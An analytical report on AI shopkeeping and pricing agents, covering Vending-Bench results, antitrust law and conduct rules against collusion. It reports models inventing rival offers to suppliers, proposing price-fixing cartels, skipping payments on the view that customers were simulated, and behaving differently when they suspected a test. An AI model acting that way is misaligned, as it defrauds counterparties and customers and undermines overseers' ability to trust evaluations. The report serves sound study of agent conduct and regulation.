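| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes | In all six games |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Yes | Yes |
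| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Yes | None |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | None seen | Joined some, refused others |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Yes | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | None seen | Joined some, refused others |

GPT-6 Astra led in September without lying, which shows that a model doesn't need to lie to do well in this test, even though success depends heavily on getting good prices from suppliers. The six models that lied averaged about $10,700 and the three that didn't averaged about $10,900, but this is weak evidence about the effect of lying because the models also differ in skill.

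None of these balances can be the result of a cartel, because the solo test has no rivals to collude with. Opus 5's $11,182 is its solo score, although TechRepublic presents it as the result of competitive operation and lists broken agreements with rivals among the ways the model earned it.

The Arena results also give little support to the idea that misconduct wins. Fable 5 started all the cartels in its games and finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Over six games, Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. Sol's honest refund policy cost it about $109 a game, a small amount next to final balances of $8,000 to $10,500 in the September Arena. In an earlier contest, GPT-5.5 refunded every customer and beat Opus 4.7, which refunded none, although GPT-5.5 also took part in some price cartels.

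Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 and made much less money, but most of its losses came from plain mistakes, so it is weaker evidence for the opposite view than it seems. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a supposed membership. It often left its machine mostly empty. In the Arena, it priced a Coke well above its competitors' and kept the price there after sales stopped, treating this as premium positioning.

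It also did much better when the testers reduced how much it reasoned, which honesty doesn't explain. At the highest setting it used about five times as many words and symbols for reasoning, so it filled its working memory and had to replace details with summaries more than twice as often. Antipov reports that Andon also traced the poor results to changes in the model's training.

Honesty may have contributed to one of the failures. Opus 4.7, which invented competing offers, got suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. Its advantage may have come partly from those inventions and partly from being more persistent, and comparing two different models can't separate the two effects.

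A single lie can make money, as it did with the $1.00 soda, but models that lie more don't reliably earn more. A cleaner test would run the same model many times with and without an instruction to make no false claims, and compare the balances. Until someone does that, the cost of honesty in this setting is unknown, though the GPT-6 Astra result suggests that a good negotiator can make up for it.

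### How much does the simulation show?

The models often knew or suspected that they were in a simulation. Opus 4.6 wrote about "in-game time", and Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. A model that cheats simulated customers might still treat real ones properly, just as bluffing at poker doesn't make a person dishonest elsewhere. Claude World reports that Andon wasn't particularly concerned about Opus 4.6's behaviour.

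Andon Labs takes the point seriously but treats simulation awareness partly as an excuse the model gives itself. Fable 5 had, after all, said that price fixing was wrong even in a simulation. Simulation awareness is also a practical problem because an agent handling real orders sees emails and account balances, just as it does in the test. If it behaves well only when it believes the people involved are real, it might one day mistake real people for simulated ones.

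A model's awareness that it is in a test also makes its good behaviour harder to interpret. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 sometimes avoided collusion because it was thinking about what punishments the simulation might contain. The same thought could lead a model to behave better in a test than in a real, unmonitored shop. It would be inconsistent to dismiss Opus 5's cartels because the model knew it was in a test but accept Opus 5.5's refusals at face value.

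Others might object that the prompt encourages this behavior by rewarding only money, and that the Arena adds pressure. A page titled *Andon Labs*, about the company's role in testing Claude, quotes the Arena instructions for Mythos Preview, which included a threat to shut down less profitable agents. The test also counts only one year of results, so the model's final balance leaves out the later damage a real business can suffer when a supplier feels cheated or a customer never comes back.

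This objection is right that the results show what the models do under pressure for profit and with no conduct rules. A shop owner who wrote better instructions would probably see less misconduct. But the prompt didn't include instructions to lie or form a cartel, and models given much the same goal behaved very differently. Many businesses will also give an agent a profit target and forget to mention honesty.

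The small number of runs is a more serious weakness. Opus 5's solo average of $11,182 has a margin of about $2,100 either way, which is larger than its lead over Opus 4.7, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5.5. Rankings of models with similar averages are therefore unreliable. Andon Labs warned against over-reading one evaluation and ran 24 more simulations because five Arena games were so few. How a model behaves in the Arena also depends on its opponents, which changed from one set of games to the next.

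Having only a few runs matters less for claims about what a model is capable of. One email with an invented quote is enough to show that a model will sometimes lie to a supplier, but estimating how often it lies takes many runs. The finding that GPT-6 Astra never lied is weaker than the finding that Opus 5.5 did, because rare lies could easily be missing from a handful of runs.

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* tested newer models with real money. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five online businesses on November 30, 2026, with $1,000 per business. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, an average of $89 per business, and sold nothing. Fable 5.2 made 11 sales and lost about $203 per business, while Gemini made one sale and lost about $256.

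Those results are weak evidence about honesty or collusion. The rules required easy refunds and banned cold outreach, so the models didn't have to decide whether to refund customers or send strangers unsolicited messages. The businesses sold different things, so they had no common price to fix, and they had only 77 hours to build relationships with suppliers they could gain from deceiving.

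## What does the law forbid, and what does it leave open?

Claude Opus 5 was right that the price-fixing scheme it first turned down would violate the Sherman Act if the businesses were real. The four Claude sellers in Lee's experiment also held prices far above the competitive level, but they never exchanged a message. Firms whose agents did the same would probably be acting legally, because US and EU rules on collusion target agreements between competitors and usually don't forbid high prices that nobody agreed on.

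### Agreement and parallel conduct

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), a case about hotel-pricing software, the Third Circuit appeals court explained that all three require some form of agreement, such as a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". Agreements between competitors to fix prices are illegal per se, which means courts won't consider arguments that they did no harm. Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

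Competitors who merely act alike haven't agreed to anything. Suppose a petrol station raises its price by five cents and the station across the road does the same an hour later. The second station's owner may have worked out that following would earn more. Anyone who sues the two stations therefore needs further evidence of an agreement, known as plus factors, such as a motive to conspire or conduct that would have hurt each firm if it had acted alone.

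EU law also covers "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate instead of competing, without reaching an agreement. But the EU's Court of Justice has long allowed firms to adapt intelligently to what their competitors do. In the 1993 Wood Pulp case, it held that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if nothing else plausibly explains them.

An agent that learns to match its rival's prices looks much like the second petrol station, since it reads a public price and responds in its owner's interest. Its records may be more revealing than a human manager's. Some of Lee's Gemini agents wrote in their notes that a price of $3.00 was a stable cooperative equilibrium. Even notes like these probably wouldn't amount to an agreement, because American law lets a seller raise its price in the hope that others will follow.

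The lawyer Donald Turner gave the best-known defence of this tolerance in 1962. He argued that sellers in a market with few sellers have to consider how the others will react, and that a court can't sensibly order them not to.

### Agreements carried out by software

Competitors who agree to fix prices break the law even if they use software to do it. The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026), a statement by Britain's competition authority, describes a 2016 case in which two online poster sellers agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and used pricing software to carry out the agreement. David Topkins, an American poster seller, pleaded guilty in 2015 to a similar scheme.

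Cases are harder when competitors never speak to each other but all use the same vendor. Lawyers compare this arrangement to a wheel. The vendor is the hub, each competitor's contract with it is a spoke, and an agreement among the competitors is the rim. Without that agreement, the per se rule doesn't apply.

Two American appeals courts have heard cases about hotels that used pricing software from the same company, Cendyn. In the first, *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, Bea (2025) wrote for the Ninth Circuit that the Las Vegas hotels would undoubtedly break the law if they agreed among themselves to follow the software's recommendations. But he found that each hotel's separate decision to buy the software did not restrain competition, even if prices then rose. The hotels had adopted it over about a decade and could reject its advice. The guests who sued didn't claim that Cendyn used one hotel's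 confidential data to advise another. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026 (Law360, *Richard Gibson, et al., Petitioners v. Cendyn Group, LLC, et al*, 2026).

In July 2026, the Third Circuit revived a lawsuit by guests of Atlantic City casino-hotels. The guests alleged that the hotels' pricing software processed each hotel's private data "along with" its competitors' data, and that hotels charged the recommended rate 90% of the time. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the lower court had read the same complaint as not alleging that data were pooled. The guests also alleged that the casinos, which used to rent rooms cheaply to attract gamblers, had sharply changed their behaviour. A casino that raised its room rates alone would risk losing gamblers to its neighbours, so the change could count as a plus factor.

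*Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels* (Goerlich, Powell and colleagues, 2026) says the two rulings may bring the issue to the Supreme Court. But the rulings conflict less than they seem to. By the time the Ninth Circuit ruled, the Las Vegas guests had dropped their claim of an agreement among the hotels, which is the central claim in the Atlantic City case. The Atlantic City guests have won only the right to continue their case and must still prove their allegations.

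### RealPage

The best-known case of this kind concerns RealPage's rent-setting software. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) alleges that landlords unlawfully shared confidential data through the software and used it to align their rents. RealPage settled without admitting wrongdoing, and a judge approved the deal in May 2026.

Under the settlement, RealPage's software generally can't use private data from competing properties when it recommends a rent, but RealPage may still train its models on such data if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. Any limits on price changes must treat increases and cuts alike, which rules out a "governor" that slows only cuts. RealPage also can't organise discussions of pricing strategy among landlords, and a monitor will check its compliance for three years.

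Under the RealPage settlement, the software can no longer base a rent on what the building next door charged in leases it signed last week. *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, by the law firm Taft, understates this change when it says landlords can carry on mostly as usual. But the settlement restricts RealPage's data rather than landlords' prices. Suppose two landlords replace RealPage with separate language-model agents that see only the rents advertised online. Those agents could settle on the same high rents, much as sellers did in Lee's experiment, without using anything the settlement prohibits.

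Other cases against RealPage continue. In October 2026, a federal court in Tennessee approved nearly $360 million in settlements with renters (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals* describes a ruling that five attorneys general can still seek fines and injunctions but can't claim money for residents covered by those settlements. A judge in Washington, D.C., has cancelled the March 2027 date for the city's own trial, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

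### When two agents make the agreement

Agents that write to each other leave better evidence than most human cartels do. In the Vending-Bench Arena, Claude models proposed minimum prices by email and rivals accepted. If two sales managers had sent those emails, a prosecutor would need little other evidence. But if no person read them, the firms could argue that software has no mind to commit to a scheme, and that nobody at either firm committed to one.

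No court seems to have ruled on this argument, but other areas of law give it little support. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, two programs can form a binding contract even if no individual knew about it. It would be odd to let a firm enforce a contract its agent made without its knowledge but escape liability for a cartel the agent formed in the same way.

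Firms are also liable for employees who disobey them. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), an appeals court upheld the company's criminal conviction under the Sherman Act after a purchasing agent joined a boycott of suppliers, even though his managers had told him not to. A firm should still tell its AI agent never to discuss prices with competitors, but by the same logic it can't count on that instruction as a defence if the agent does so anyway. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors similarly treat a pricing algorithm like an employee or consultant working under the firm's control.

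Punishment depends more on what people knew. American prosecutors have to prove intent in a criminal antitrust case, but customers who sue for damages don't. If a firm's agent formed a cartel without its managers' knowledge, the firm could owe its American customers three times their losses while none of the managers faced prison. In the EU, the Commission can fine a firm that was merely negligent.

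A court that needs to decide what someone knew could look to the programmer. Singapore's Court of Appeal did this in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after trading programs exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate. It considered what the programmer of one of them had known and intended, because the program could only carry out the rules he had written. This test works much better for fixed rules than for language models. Opus 5 proposed its cartels without being told to, and the person who set it up may not have intended this.

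It makes more sense to ask what the firm should have foreseen. The CMA already takes this approach to shared data. A firm may be breaking the law if it could reasonably expect that its software's advice draws on a competitor's confidential information, even if nobody said so. Anthropic and Andon Labs have published examples of agents forming cartels, so a firm that gives such an agent a profit target and its competitors' email addresses should foresee that it might form one.

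A firm can also be liable for proposing collusion, or for staying silent when it receives a proposal. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats an invitation to collude as an unfair method of competition even if the rival refuses. In *Eturas* (2016), a Lithuanian booking system had sent travel agencies a message announcing a cap on discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have colluded unless they distanced themselves from it, for instance by objecting. An agent that receives a price-fixing proposal should therefore refuse in writing and alert a person. If it says nothing and later raises its price, its owner may have trouble proving that the increase was unrelated to the proposal.

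### New rules for pricing software

California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, bans the use of a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an agreement to restrain trade. It defines the term as any method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence a price. The data don't have to be confidential, so two shops whose agents run on the same language model and watch each other's prices might fit that definition, but they would violate this ban only if they also had an agreement. The law separately forbids coercing anyone into adopting the algorithm's price. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action.

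New York's law on rent-setting software, in force since December 2025, goes further in one industry. It targets landlords who knowingly or recklessly set rents using software that collects and analyses data from several owners, even public data, and then recommends terms. RealPage sued in November 2025, arguing that the law violates its right to free speech. The objection has some force when the software only analyses advertised rents, which anyone may read and discuss. But a law that covered only confidential data would leave out the agents in the pricing experiments, which mostly needed only each other's posted prices.

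Britain has a broader power that doesn't depend on an agreement. The CMA says in its statement that it may be able to investigate a market and remedy coordination without deciding whether the firms reached an understanding. It could use this power against agents that had learned on their own to keep prices high. But such an investigation deals with one market at a time and doesn't punish past conduct, so firms have less reason to prevent the problem.

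The CMA also advises firms that use language models for pricing to test different prompts and include explicit instructions against collusion. It has extended its leniency policy to firms that report exchanging sensitive information through a shared algorithm, and it pays up to £250,000 for tips about cartels.

American firms have less guidance from regulators. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. In February 2026 they asked the public what new guidelines should cover, and listed algorithmic pricing among the possible topics. The new guidelines were still in progress in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Several of the antitrust experts the Chamber consulted wanted clearer rules on software that uses private data from multiple competitors.

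### High prices, lies and market manipulation

An American firm may generally charge as much as customers will pay. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court held that even a monopolist may charge monopoly prices, because the prospect of doing so encourages firms to take risks and innovate. Firms may not, however, gain or keep a monopoly by shutting out competitors. Many states also limit price increases for necessities during an emergency. An agent that reprices automatically could easily violate these limits. EU law goes further and forbids dominant firms to charge unfairly high prices, but authorities rarely bring such cases because they find it hard to say what a fair price would be.

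The law also lets bargainers keep useful information to themselves. In *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817), a tobacco buyer had learned before the seller that a peace treaty would end the blockade of New Orleans. The price soon rose by 30% to 50%. The Supreme Court held that the buyer had no duty to reveal the news. Modern law makes exceptions, particularly for hidden defects. In many states, for example, home sellers have to disclose serious defects.

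A person who knowingly makes a false statement of fact to win a deal, however, can be liable for fraud if the other side reasonably relies on it and loses money. Lawyers usually treat false claims about the most one would pay as ordinary haggling, but inventing a rival offer is riskier. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corp.* (1952), the highest court in Massachusetts let a tenant sue a landlord who had obtained a higher rent by inventing a competing offer. Opus 5.5 did much the same when it got the supplier to match a fictitious $1.00 price for soda.

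Fraud requires knowledge that the statement is false, which again raises the problem of whose knowledge counts. Other rules don't require that knowledge. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about discounts for bereaved travellers, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him for negligent misrepresentation. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The FTC can also act against deceptive sales practices without proving that anyone meant to deceive. An agent that falsely tells a customer it has sent a refund could therefore make its owner liable even if no employee knew.

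Financial and commodity markets have stricter rules, because false signals there mislead everyone who uses the price. American law makes it a crime to corner a commodity or manipulate its price, so the dealer who locks up tin to make it look scarce could face prosecution. It also bans spoofing, which is placing orders one intends to cancel before anyone can accept them. The trader Michael Coscia went to prison for spoofing with software, and the programmer who wrote the software testified that Coscia had wanted a decoy.

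A trading agent that discovers spoofing by trial and error may leave no such witness. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation handles this better, since it covers orders likely to give a misleading signal, whatever the trader intended. Neither approach clearly covers the speculators in Dou, Goldstein and Ji's simulation, which earned more by trading cautiously, without sending false signals or making an agreement.

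### Proposals to close the gap

Some lawyers think the law should treat tacit collusion as an agreement. Richard Posner argued in 1969 that sellers who keep prices high by watching each other have reached a meeting of minds, even if they never speak. Turner's objection, that a court couldn't tell the sellers what to do instead, is weaker when software sets the price. A court could order a firm to use an algorithm that picks the best price assuming its rivals won't change theirs in response. This would require much less of the firm than price taking. In the earlier market with two sellers, the equivalent rule for quantities would lead to the Nash price of $40, while price taking would lead to a price equal to the $10 cost.

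The economist Joseph Harrington's *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018) proposes banning algorithms with features that support collusion. The law focuses on communication between people partly because nobody can observe their strategies. But investigators can examine an algorithm's code, or feed it different prices and see how it responds. Under his proposal, researchers would let algorithms compete in simulated markets to identify these features, then check that banning them would lower prices without losing the software's benefits. An obvious candidate for a ban is a rule that punishes a competitor for cutting its price.

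But punishment is hard to tell apart from competition. A shop that cuts its price after a rival does may be starting a price war to discipline the rival or just trying to keep its customers. Even the price wars in the best-known Q-learning experiment may not have been punishment. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that high prices can also arise without threats, and a ban on punishment would miss these. Banning the standard learning algorithms that can produce them would be a mistake, because the same algorithms can also produce competitive prices.

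A simpler rule would stop algorithms from using competitors' prices at all. In the example with a fast and a slow shop, both would then charge $21 instead of the $42 they charge under price matching. Calvano and colleagues also found that algorithms with no memory of past prices stayed close to the competitive level, which gives the rule some support. But a seller who can't see a rival's price of $10 doesn't know to offer $9.99. Limiting how often sellers may change their prices would interfere less with ordinary undercutting, but the limit would have to apply to every seller, unlike the settlement that slowed a single petrol retailer.

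Language-model agents pose a further difficulty because their pricing strategy isn't written in code. Jain and Kiran (2025), in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, want firms to disclose the prompts they give to pricing agents and test different wordings before use. They had two Google Gemini agents decide how much of each of two products to make. When the prompt stressed efficiency, each agent took over one product after two rounds. With a prompt to dominate the competition, they had only partly specialised after five rounds. The test ran for ten rounds with each prompt, and firms can specialise for innocent reasons, so it is weak evidence of collusion.

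Fish and colleagues' experiments are better evidence that wording matters, but a regulator would have found nothing objectionable in the prompt that led GPT-4 to near-monopoly profits. So disclosure alone would achieve little. A workable ban would have to apply to how the whole system, including the model, the prompt and the data it sees, behaves in tests. It would also have to deal with models that change every few months.

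The table sets out the present position for five kinds of conduct, assuming that a firm answers for what its agent does.

| Conduct | United States | EU and UK |
|---|---|---|
| Hard bargaining | Lawful, including silence about one's own price limit | Generally lawful, with some limits on powerful buyers such as supermarkets |
| Unilateral market power | High prices are generally lawful, but shutting out rivals to gain or keep a monopoly is not | Lawful unless a dominant firm abuses its position, which can include charging unfair prices |
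| Tacit collusion | Lawful without an agreement | Lawful without an agreement or concerted practice, though the CMA may be able to order changes in a UK market |
| Explicit collusion | Illegal per se, with triple damages for customers and possible prison for people who took part knowingly | Illegal, with fines of up to 10% of a firm's turnover |
| Deception | Fraud if knowing; careless or unintended falsehoods can also bring liability | Misrepresentation, or an unfair commercial practice if the victim is a consumer |

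## Can an agent be specified and trained to compete fairly?

An agent that obeys the law will stay out of cartels, but it can still keep prices far above cost. A developer or firm that wants better conduct needs a conduct rule, a written or trained constraint on how an agent may behave in a market. The agent must be able to follow the rule with the information it has, and must keep following it when breaking it would be profitable.

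### Five rules for two sellers

In the market with two sellers, a unit costs $10 to make, the Nash price is $40 and the monopoly price is $55. The table shows where prices could end up if both sellers' agents pursue profit subject to a single rule.

| Rule | Price | What the agent has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Charge what another unit costs to make | $10 | Its own costs |
| Do whatever earns most if rivals carry on as they are | $40 | Its own costs, what rivals are doing and how buyers respond to prices |
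| Make no agreements with rivals | $40 to $55 | Who its rivals are and what counts as an agreement |
| Obey the law | $40 to $55 | The law wherever it trades, including points no court has settled |
| Make no false statements | $40 to $55 | Whether it believes what it is saying |

Charging only the unit cost of $10 is best for buyers, but the example has so far left out fixed costs. Suppose each firm also pays $400 for design work, however much it sells. At $10 a unit, it never recovers the $400 and eventually closes. The lowest price that covers all its costs is $20, at which each firm sells 40 units at a margin of $10. An agent could follow a rule to charge its average cost, but it would have to predict its sales to know how much of the $400 to add to the price of each unit. Its owner would also have less reason to keep costs down, because buyers would pay them.

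An agent's best reply is whatever action earns it the most if its rivals carry on as they are. A rule of always choosing the best reply allows unilateral market power but not collusion. Suppose both firms start at the monopoly price and take turns choosing their best reply. The price goes from $55 to $43.75, then to $38.13 and $40.94, and soon settles at $40, without either firm having to know what a fair price would be.

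A rival that knows about the rule can exploit it. If the rival commits to making 45 units, the agent's best reply is to make 22.5. The price falls to $32.50, which is good for buyers, but the agent's principal earns $506 instead of $900. When sellers post prices, buyers can lose. In the example of two shops repricing at different speeds, the slow shop raised its price because it could count on the fast one to raise its price too, though by less.

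Keppo and colleagues' experiment gives some evidence that language models can follow a rule like this. Two sellers told to care only about the current round settled at the Nash price. Prices stayed above that level when only one seller was given this instruction, so the rule works best when it covers every seller.

An agent can follow a ban on agreements without knowing costs or demand. A firm can partly enforce the ban by giving the agent no way to write to competitors. But sellers in Lee's experiment reached high prices without exchanging messages, so the ban would not have stopped them. A rule to obey the law would not have stopped them either, and it is harder to follow because the law on matters such as rent-setting software differs from state to state.

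A ban on false statements doesn't affect the price here, since these buyers know what they are getting and never haggle. It matters a lot in negotiations, and it is the easiest of the five to follow. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, had the real figure in front of it when it misquoted its old supplier's price to a new supplier.

An agent could follow several of these rules at once. If it told the truth, made no agreements and played its best reply, it would charge $40 in this market, and it would need to know little more than a competent pricing manager does. A lower price would require a cost rule, and someone would then have to check the costs and find another way to pay for whatever the price doesn't cover.

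### Cost-based offers in electricity

Regulators have years of experience with cost rules in electricity markets. Power is expensive to store and customers barely react to hourly price changes, so a company whose plant the grid can't do without could charge almost any price.

From 2007 to 2018, generators on the island of Ireland sold into a shared pool under a Bidding Code of Practice. Their offers had to reflect short-run marginal cost, the difference between a plant's cost to its owner that day if it ran and if it didn't. The rule always applied, whether or not a generator had market power. Generators also received separate payments for being available, which helped cover their fixed costs. This is one solution to the $400 problem.

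Generators had to value fuel at what they could sell it for, not what they had paid for it. If a plant had bought gas at €20 under an old contract and could resell it for €30, its cost of burning the gas was €30, because it gave up that sale. This is good economics, but it makes cost a matter of judgement. One generating company took the regulator to court over whether its offers could include a new levy on free carbon permits. A 2018 market redesign limited the cost rule to part of the balancing market, which corrects last-minute mismatches between supply and demand.

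PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 American states and Washington, D.C., applies its cost rule only when it finds market power. When a power line is full, only plants on the far side can supply the extra power needed there, so fewer suppliers compete. PJM then checks whether that need could be met without a given supplier and the two largest other suppliers. If not, the supplier fails the test, and PJM can cap its offer at its cost plus 10%.

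Suppose an area needs 100 megawatts and five suppliers could provide 60, 50, 40, 30 and 20. Without the smallest supplier and the two largest, only 70 megawatts remain, so the smallest fails PJM's test. The other four fail too. PJM removes three suppliers at once because a few companies might raise prices together without talking. The test therefore limits prices in markets where tacit collusion would be easy, and nobody has to prove an agreement first, as competition law mostly requires.

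Generators have found ways around such rules. PJM keeps both a cost-based offer and an ordinary one for each plant, and its software picks whichever looks cheaper overall. PJM's independent market monitor has long complained that an owner can make the ordinary offer cheap at low output and expensive at high output, so that the software picks it and the owner still earns a large margin. Grid operators also compensate plants that lose money by running when asked. In 2013 the bank JPMorgan paid $410 million to settle allegations that its traders had designed offers in California and the Midwest to collect such payments. An AI agent with a profit target could look for loopholes like these much faster than a human trader.

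PJM's test would also need changes to work for other goods, because it relies on power plants having a fixed capacity. Each of Lee's four sellers could have supplied every customer alone, so all four would have passed, even though four Claude sellers kept prices far above the Nash level. The test suits hotels on a busy weekend better than software or online shops with full warehouses.

### What developers have written

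AI companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave, but these contain little about prices. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its document, the Model Spec, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty, human agency and care (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and that care includes following professional norms. These values don't determine whether a pricing agent should charge $40 or $55.

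OpenAI's rule about the law is more definite. The earlier October 2025 version of the Spec has "root" rules that neither developers nor users can override, including one to avoid violating the law (OpenAI, 2025). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found that the new version emphasizes this more. A shop owner therefore shouldn't be able to order a GPT agent to fix prices with a competitor. Tacit collusion is usually legal, so the root rule doesn't cover it.

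Two of the additions Mowshowitz describes would matter in a market. A model should not get around a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly, which should stop an agent from passing price proposals to a rival through a shared supplier. It should also treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a simulation, unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise. That would rule out Claude Fable 5's reasoning in Vending-Bench that it could skip a payment because the customers were simulated. But OpenAI lets users switch off the general principle of controlling side effects.

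OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published before the October revision, describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal and not one its models should pursue on their own. A GPT agent would therefore let its principal decide whether to give up a lawful profit by lowering prices for the public's sake. This fits Heath's view that an agent may not be generous with someone else's money.

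Mowshowitz argues that many of the Spec's new examples don't teach a model what to do in hard cases, because their answers are obvious for several reasons at once. Pricing against a single rival is a hard case, because each step towards $55 can be legal and sensible on its own.

The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 addresses bargaining more directly. It says Claude should almost never lie to or actively deceive anyone it deals with. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. An agent that followed this would keep its principal's price limit private but would never invent a rival offer.

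Claude models have not always followed the constitution. In Vending-Bench, a test that rewarded only money, Opus 5.5 gave suppliers false prices and Opus 5 proposed cartels. The constitution may still have had some effect, since Opus 5.5 repeatedly rejected collusion. But a firm can't assume that a model will follow its developer's document. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes a similar admission from OpenAI that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

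Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, ranks human control above finishing a task. Under the draft, a model should fail at a task rather than work around the rules, so a shopkeeping agent that could reach its profit target only by lying would have to miss the target. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so there is no evidence of how well it works.

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that developers build agents to refuse illegal acts even when their principals order them. They would also have the law place duties on the agents directly, without making them legal persons. A law-following agent would refuse to join a cartel that would earn $300,000 and carries a one-in-ten chance of a $1 million fine, even though an agent that only weighs costs would join it.

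The proposal would also help when a firm's agent joins a cartel without anyone at the firm knowing, because the agent itself would have broken a duty. But a law-following agent would avoid only what the law prohibits. It would stay out of Opus 5's cartels but could still behave like Lee's silent sellers. It would also have to decide legal questions on which judges disagree, such as when competitors may share pricing software.

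### Warnings and penalties

A firm or a marketplace can add its own rules to the developer's. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, January 2026) compared a written rule with one backed by penalties. Two agents each decided how much of two products to make. The setup copied an earlier study in which each firm could make a different product more cheaply, and the firms colluded without communicating by each leaving one product to the other.

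Some agents got no rule. Others got a written ban on colluding, dividing up the market and restricting output. A third set traded under a monitoring program that checked production figures after each round. The program first warned a firm, then fined it 35%, 75% and finally 100% of the round's profit, and could suspend it from the market. A firm that changed its behaviour could return to good standing. A public file listed all the rules and penalties, and the program could do nothing that the file didn't list.

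The researchers graded collusion from 0 to 4 by how far the firms specialised beyond the Nash level. They ran 90 games under each condition, with models from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

| | No rule | Written ban | Monitoring and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Games with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban made almost no difference on average, but its effect varied by model. The average grade fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for Grok-4 Fast and rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini. Each of these averages comes from only 15 games, so some of the difference may be chance.

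The ban was also unclear. It combined an instruction not to limit production to push prices above competitive levels with an instruction for firms to maximise their own profit. In the market with two sellers, an agent could read the first instruction as requiring a price of $10, while the second leads to $40. A clearer ban might have worked better.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a simple condition for penalties to deter collusion:

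chance of a penalty × size of the penalty ≥ extra profit from colluding

In the two-seller market, colluding at $55 earns each firm an extra $112.50 a round. If the monitor catches it a quarter of the time, the penalty has to be at least $450 to offset that gain. A fine of 35% of that round's profit would be $354, which is too little, but a fine of 75% would be enough.

The program took action in 81 of the 90 games and imposed 427 fines, so most firms broke the rules first and adjusted afterwards. It also told them each round where they stood and advised them to diversify. The researchers measured success by how much the firms had diversified, so the agents may have learned to satisfy the program more than to compete. The published results don't include prices, so they don't show how much buyers gained. The researchers warn that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds.

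Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, measured prices in Fish and colleagues' market, with DeepSeek-V3.1 running both sellers. He used the profit prompt and the undercutting prompt from their study and tried three interventions, with seven runs for each prompt. The price index in the table is 0 at the Nash price and 1 at the monopoly price.

| Intervention | Nash price | Price with profit prompt | Index with profit prompt | Price with undercutting prompt |
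|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.47 | 1.73 | 0.57 | 1.40 |
| Warning in the prompt | 1.47 | 1.58 | 0.24 | 1.45 |
| Damages taken from profit | 1.47 | 1.51 | 0.08 | 1.43 |
| A third seller | 1.39 | 1.33 | −0.37 | 1.29 |

The two-sentence warning told the agents that an antitrust regulator was watching and might penalise sustained high prices. It removed more than half of the excess over the Nash price, so written rules can help, but six of the seven runs with the profit prompt stayed above that price.

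Changing the wording of the goal lowered prices more than either the warning or the damages did. With the undercutting prompt and no regulator, prices averaged $1.40, below the Nash price. This is the easiest fix in the study to apply, but it may not carry over to other models. GPT-4 sellers with the same prompt still charged $1.69.

A simulated regulator watched prices over 25 rounds and became more likely to act as they rose towards the monopoly level. It kept a running total of what each firm had overcharged and deducted part of that total from the firm's profits every round as damages. Garra didn't tell the agents about this, and he found no clear sign in their notes that they had worked it out. They saw only that high prices earned less than they would have without the damages.

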